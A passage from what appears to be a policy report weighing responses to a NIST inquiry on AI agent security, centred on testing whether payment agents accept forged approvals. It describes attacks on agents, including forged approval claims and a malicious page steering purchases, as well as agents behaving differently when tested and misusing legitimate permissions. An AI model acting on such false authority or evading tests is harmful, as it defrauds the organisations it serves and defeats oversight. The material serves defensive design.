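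*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the response from the AI search company Perplexity, takes a more cautious version of this position. It says that principles from 1975, such as least privilege, are still relevant but need new ways of being applied. Older systems give people broad permissions partly because people act slowly and fear being caught. An agent can misuse the same permissions much faster, and the threat of punishment may not deter it.

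Others put more weight on what is new. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, the response from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argued that organisations now have to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution, and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) went further, arguing that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm that no infrastructure control would prevent. It asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field of security.

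Mallah identified the omission that matters most for false authority, which is that existing frameworks do not address the "principal hierarchy" (the relationship between users, developers, platforms, agents and sub-agents) or settle whose instructions take priority in a conflict. He wanted testers to examine how an agent behaves when principals contradict each other, when someone asks for unauthorized permissions, and when a request is close to the limit of the agent's authority. Of these respondents, he came closest to asking for delegated-authority testing. Case B would still need its own test, because the thief is not a principal and the request does not look like a conflict.

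The two camps are closer than they sound. Mallah also asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and AWS also wanted behavioural tests. They disagree mainly about how much the extensions have to add. Case B would need only a modest addition, because companies have long required a second person to confirm a payment. The addition would apply that rule to an agent that can mistake a claim of approval for the approval itself.

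A respondent's preferred architecture can also reflect its business. TPI warned that if NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, every competitor would have to build to it. *AI agents are handling real money*, by Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, similarly warned that standards written without open-source developers would lead to rules that only large, integrated platforms could meet. A test that measures outcomes would favour particular products less than a rule that prescribes a token format.

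### Whether outside permissions make behavioural tests secondary

AWS argues that organisations should begin with a "security box", a set of fixed controls outside the model. The box checks every action and blocks forbidden ones, regardless of the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues give examples of such controls, including lists of permitted tools and limits on how often an agent can make payments. Anthropic advises organisations to ask how much damage a compromised model could do, as well as whether someone can compromise it.

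On this view, a test of the model's behaviour measures the least dependable layer of protection. TPI reports that two think tanks cited adaptive attacks that defeated model defences more than 90% of the time. Demonstrating high reliability also takes many tests. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. To support 99.999% with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 300,000 forged requests without a failure.

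Case B, however, stays within the agent's permissions. Siskind and colleagues describe most failures of agents as "authority failures", in which the agent had permission for something it should never have been allowed to do. That describes case A at a company with no payment ceiling, but not case B, where the agent needs permission to update bank details to do its job. Consensys described the problem more exactly, writing that an agent can use legitimate permissions "in ways its principal never intended". Hayum and colleagues gave another example, of a malicious web page that leads a purchasing agent to accept grossly inflated prices.

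A history of good decisions is not enough to show how an agent handles forged requests either. AWS proposes that organisations record what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened, then relax oversight once the record shows sustained agreement. This could work well for common mistakes, but fraud is rare. If one request in 1,000 is forged, there is a 74% chance that a record of 300 requests contains no forgeries. The company would have to add forged requests of its own to learn anything about case B.

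#### Bringing case B inside the box

Supporters of outside controls can reasonably answer that the company set the wrong limits on the agent's permissions. Under transaction-bound approval, the payment service releases money to a changed account only after an entitled person has approved that exact payment. Case B then falls outside the agent's own permissions, so even if the agent believes the thief, it can't release the money without that approval.

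Li and colleagues describe a research system, CaMeL, that could produce a similar result. One model plans the work and sees only the user's request. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails, and the software tracks all data from that material to keep it from influencing privileged operations. An account number from an email would stay marked as untrusted, so the software could refuse to send money to that account. But it would also refuse a genuine supplier's new account number, so someone would still have to approve the change.

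#### What approvals cost

Many of the same respondents warn that approvals use up human attention. The OpenID Foundation says that approving each action stops working when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions in a session. AWS adds that reflexive approval shifts liability to reviewers whom the organisation has put "in a position to fail". Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but in a different way. Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval in payments, because a transfer may be irreversible by the time someone notices it.

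The time spent on approvals depends on which actions need them. Suppose the company pays 20,000 invoices a year and receives 1,000 requests to change bank details, and the finance chief needs two minutes for each approval. Approving every payment would take 667 hours a year, while approving only the bank detail changes would take 33. The OpenID Foundation recommends setting such rules in advance and enforcing them where the system grants permissions.

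Li and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only when the estimated risk of an action exceeds a limit the user has set. This would save time, but the estimate should not come from the agent, which may already have accepted the false approval.

A separate detector could estimate the risk instead. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 requests are forged, and a detector flags 90% of the forged requests and 5% of the genuine ones. It would send the finance chief about 59 requests, about 50 of them genuine. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is fairly accurate, a problem Li and colleagues call the base-rate fallacy. The finance chief would review 94% fewer requests, but one forged request a year would get through on average, and perhaps more once thieves learned what the detector flags.

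Behavioural tests help the company decide whether the approvals are worth their cost. If each forged request is for $4,800 and the agent would accept all ten, checking the 1,000 changes prevents a loss of $48,000, or $48 per check. If tests show that the agent accepts only 10% of forged requests, each check prevents an average loss of $4.80. At two minutes a check, the approvals pay for themselves only if the finance chief's time costs less than $144 an hour. This assumes that the finance chief catches every forgery. It also assumes that thieves do not send more after finding a weakness, and because they might, a cautious company might keep the approvals even at a higher cost.

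Fixed controls should come first for actions that can send money to the wrong person. Behavioural tests are most useful for the many smaller actions that nobody has time to approve.

### An illustrative test requirement

The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any standard:

> An organisation whose agent can make payments, or change where payments go, shall record who may approve each of those actions. It shall test the complete system with pairs of identically worded requests, one with a valid approval on record and one without. The pairs shall include actions within the agent's permissions. The invalid requests shall cover approvals that are missing, expired, given for a different transaction or misreported by another agent. The organisation shall report how many valid and invalid requests the system carried out, how many it passed to a person, what that person decided,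 and how many attempts the testers had. It shall repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

The opening sentence adds a missing requirement, and the rest describes how to test it. Without that sentence, a company could avoid the test by deciding that none of its agent's actions needed approval. The text has no pass mark, because an acceptable failure rate for $4,800 payments might be far too high for $4.8 million ones. A regulator or buyer would have to set one.

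**It could be too prescriptive.** Anthropic told NIST that rigid rules could lock in designs before anyone knows which work best, and that controls in individual products are especially hard to standardise from outside. The illustration leaves the design open, since a company could pass by using an approvals register, by requiring signed approvals for exact payments, or by removing the agent's ability to edit bank details. The illustration requires a record of who may approve what, but a well-run finance department should already have one.

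**Small companies may be unable to afford delegated-authority testing.** ACT, the app developers' association, raised this concern about NIST's guidance in general. A company that relies on its model's judgment would need hundreds of test requests to show a low failure rate. A company whose payment software checks every approval would need far fewer, because the software applies the same rule each time and testers mainly look for ways around it. A testing requirement would therefore push small companies towards fixed controls, which are probably safer, but it would also benefit the vendors that sell those controls. Siskind and colleagues proposed a national testing service for federal agencies without their own testers, and a similar service could help small companies.

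Delegated-authority testing may be redundant for a company with complete outside controls, which should pass easily. The test would still be worth running, because it could reveal an action that those controls do not cover, such as a bulk import of supplier records that skips the approval check.

If delegated-authority testers sent the finance chief 300 forged requests, they could cause the fatigue that leads to careless approvals. They should stop most test requests before they reach a person and let only a few through. Testers can't measure a precise error rate from so few, but they can check whether the approval screen displays the new account number and whether the finance chief notices it.

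**An organisation could meet it with a weak test.** The wording requires the organisation to disclose how many attempts testers had, but not to use testers who adapt their attacks, which Li and colleagues consider essential. It also doesn't require an independent assessor or a check on whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Mallah considers self-assessment insufficient and regards results as invalid without that check. A regulator should add all three conditions for agents that control large payments, but for agents that control small ones, the conditions could cost more than the losses they prevent.

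**Delegated-authority testing would miss harm from genuine instructions.** In Anthropic's example of the deleted emails, the rightful user gave the order and the agent misread it. The agent would still delete the wrong messages even if every approval on record were valid. Testing for such misreadings would need pairs of instructions with different meanings, and someone would have to decide what the user had meant.
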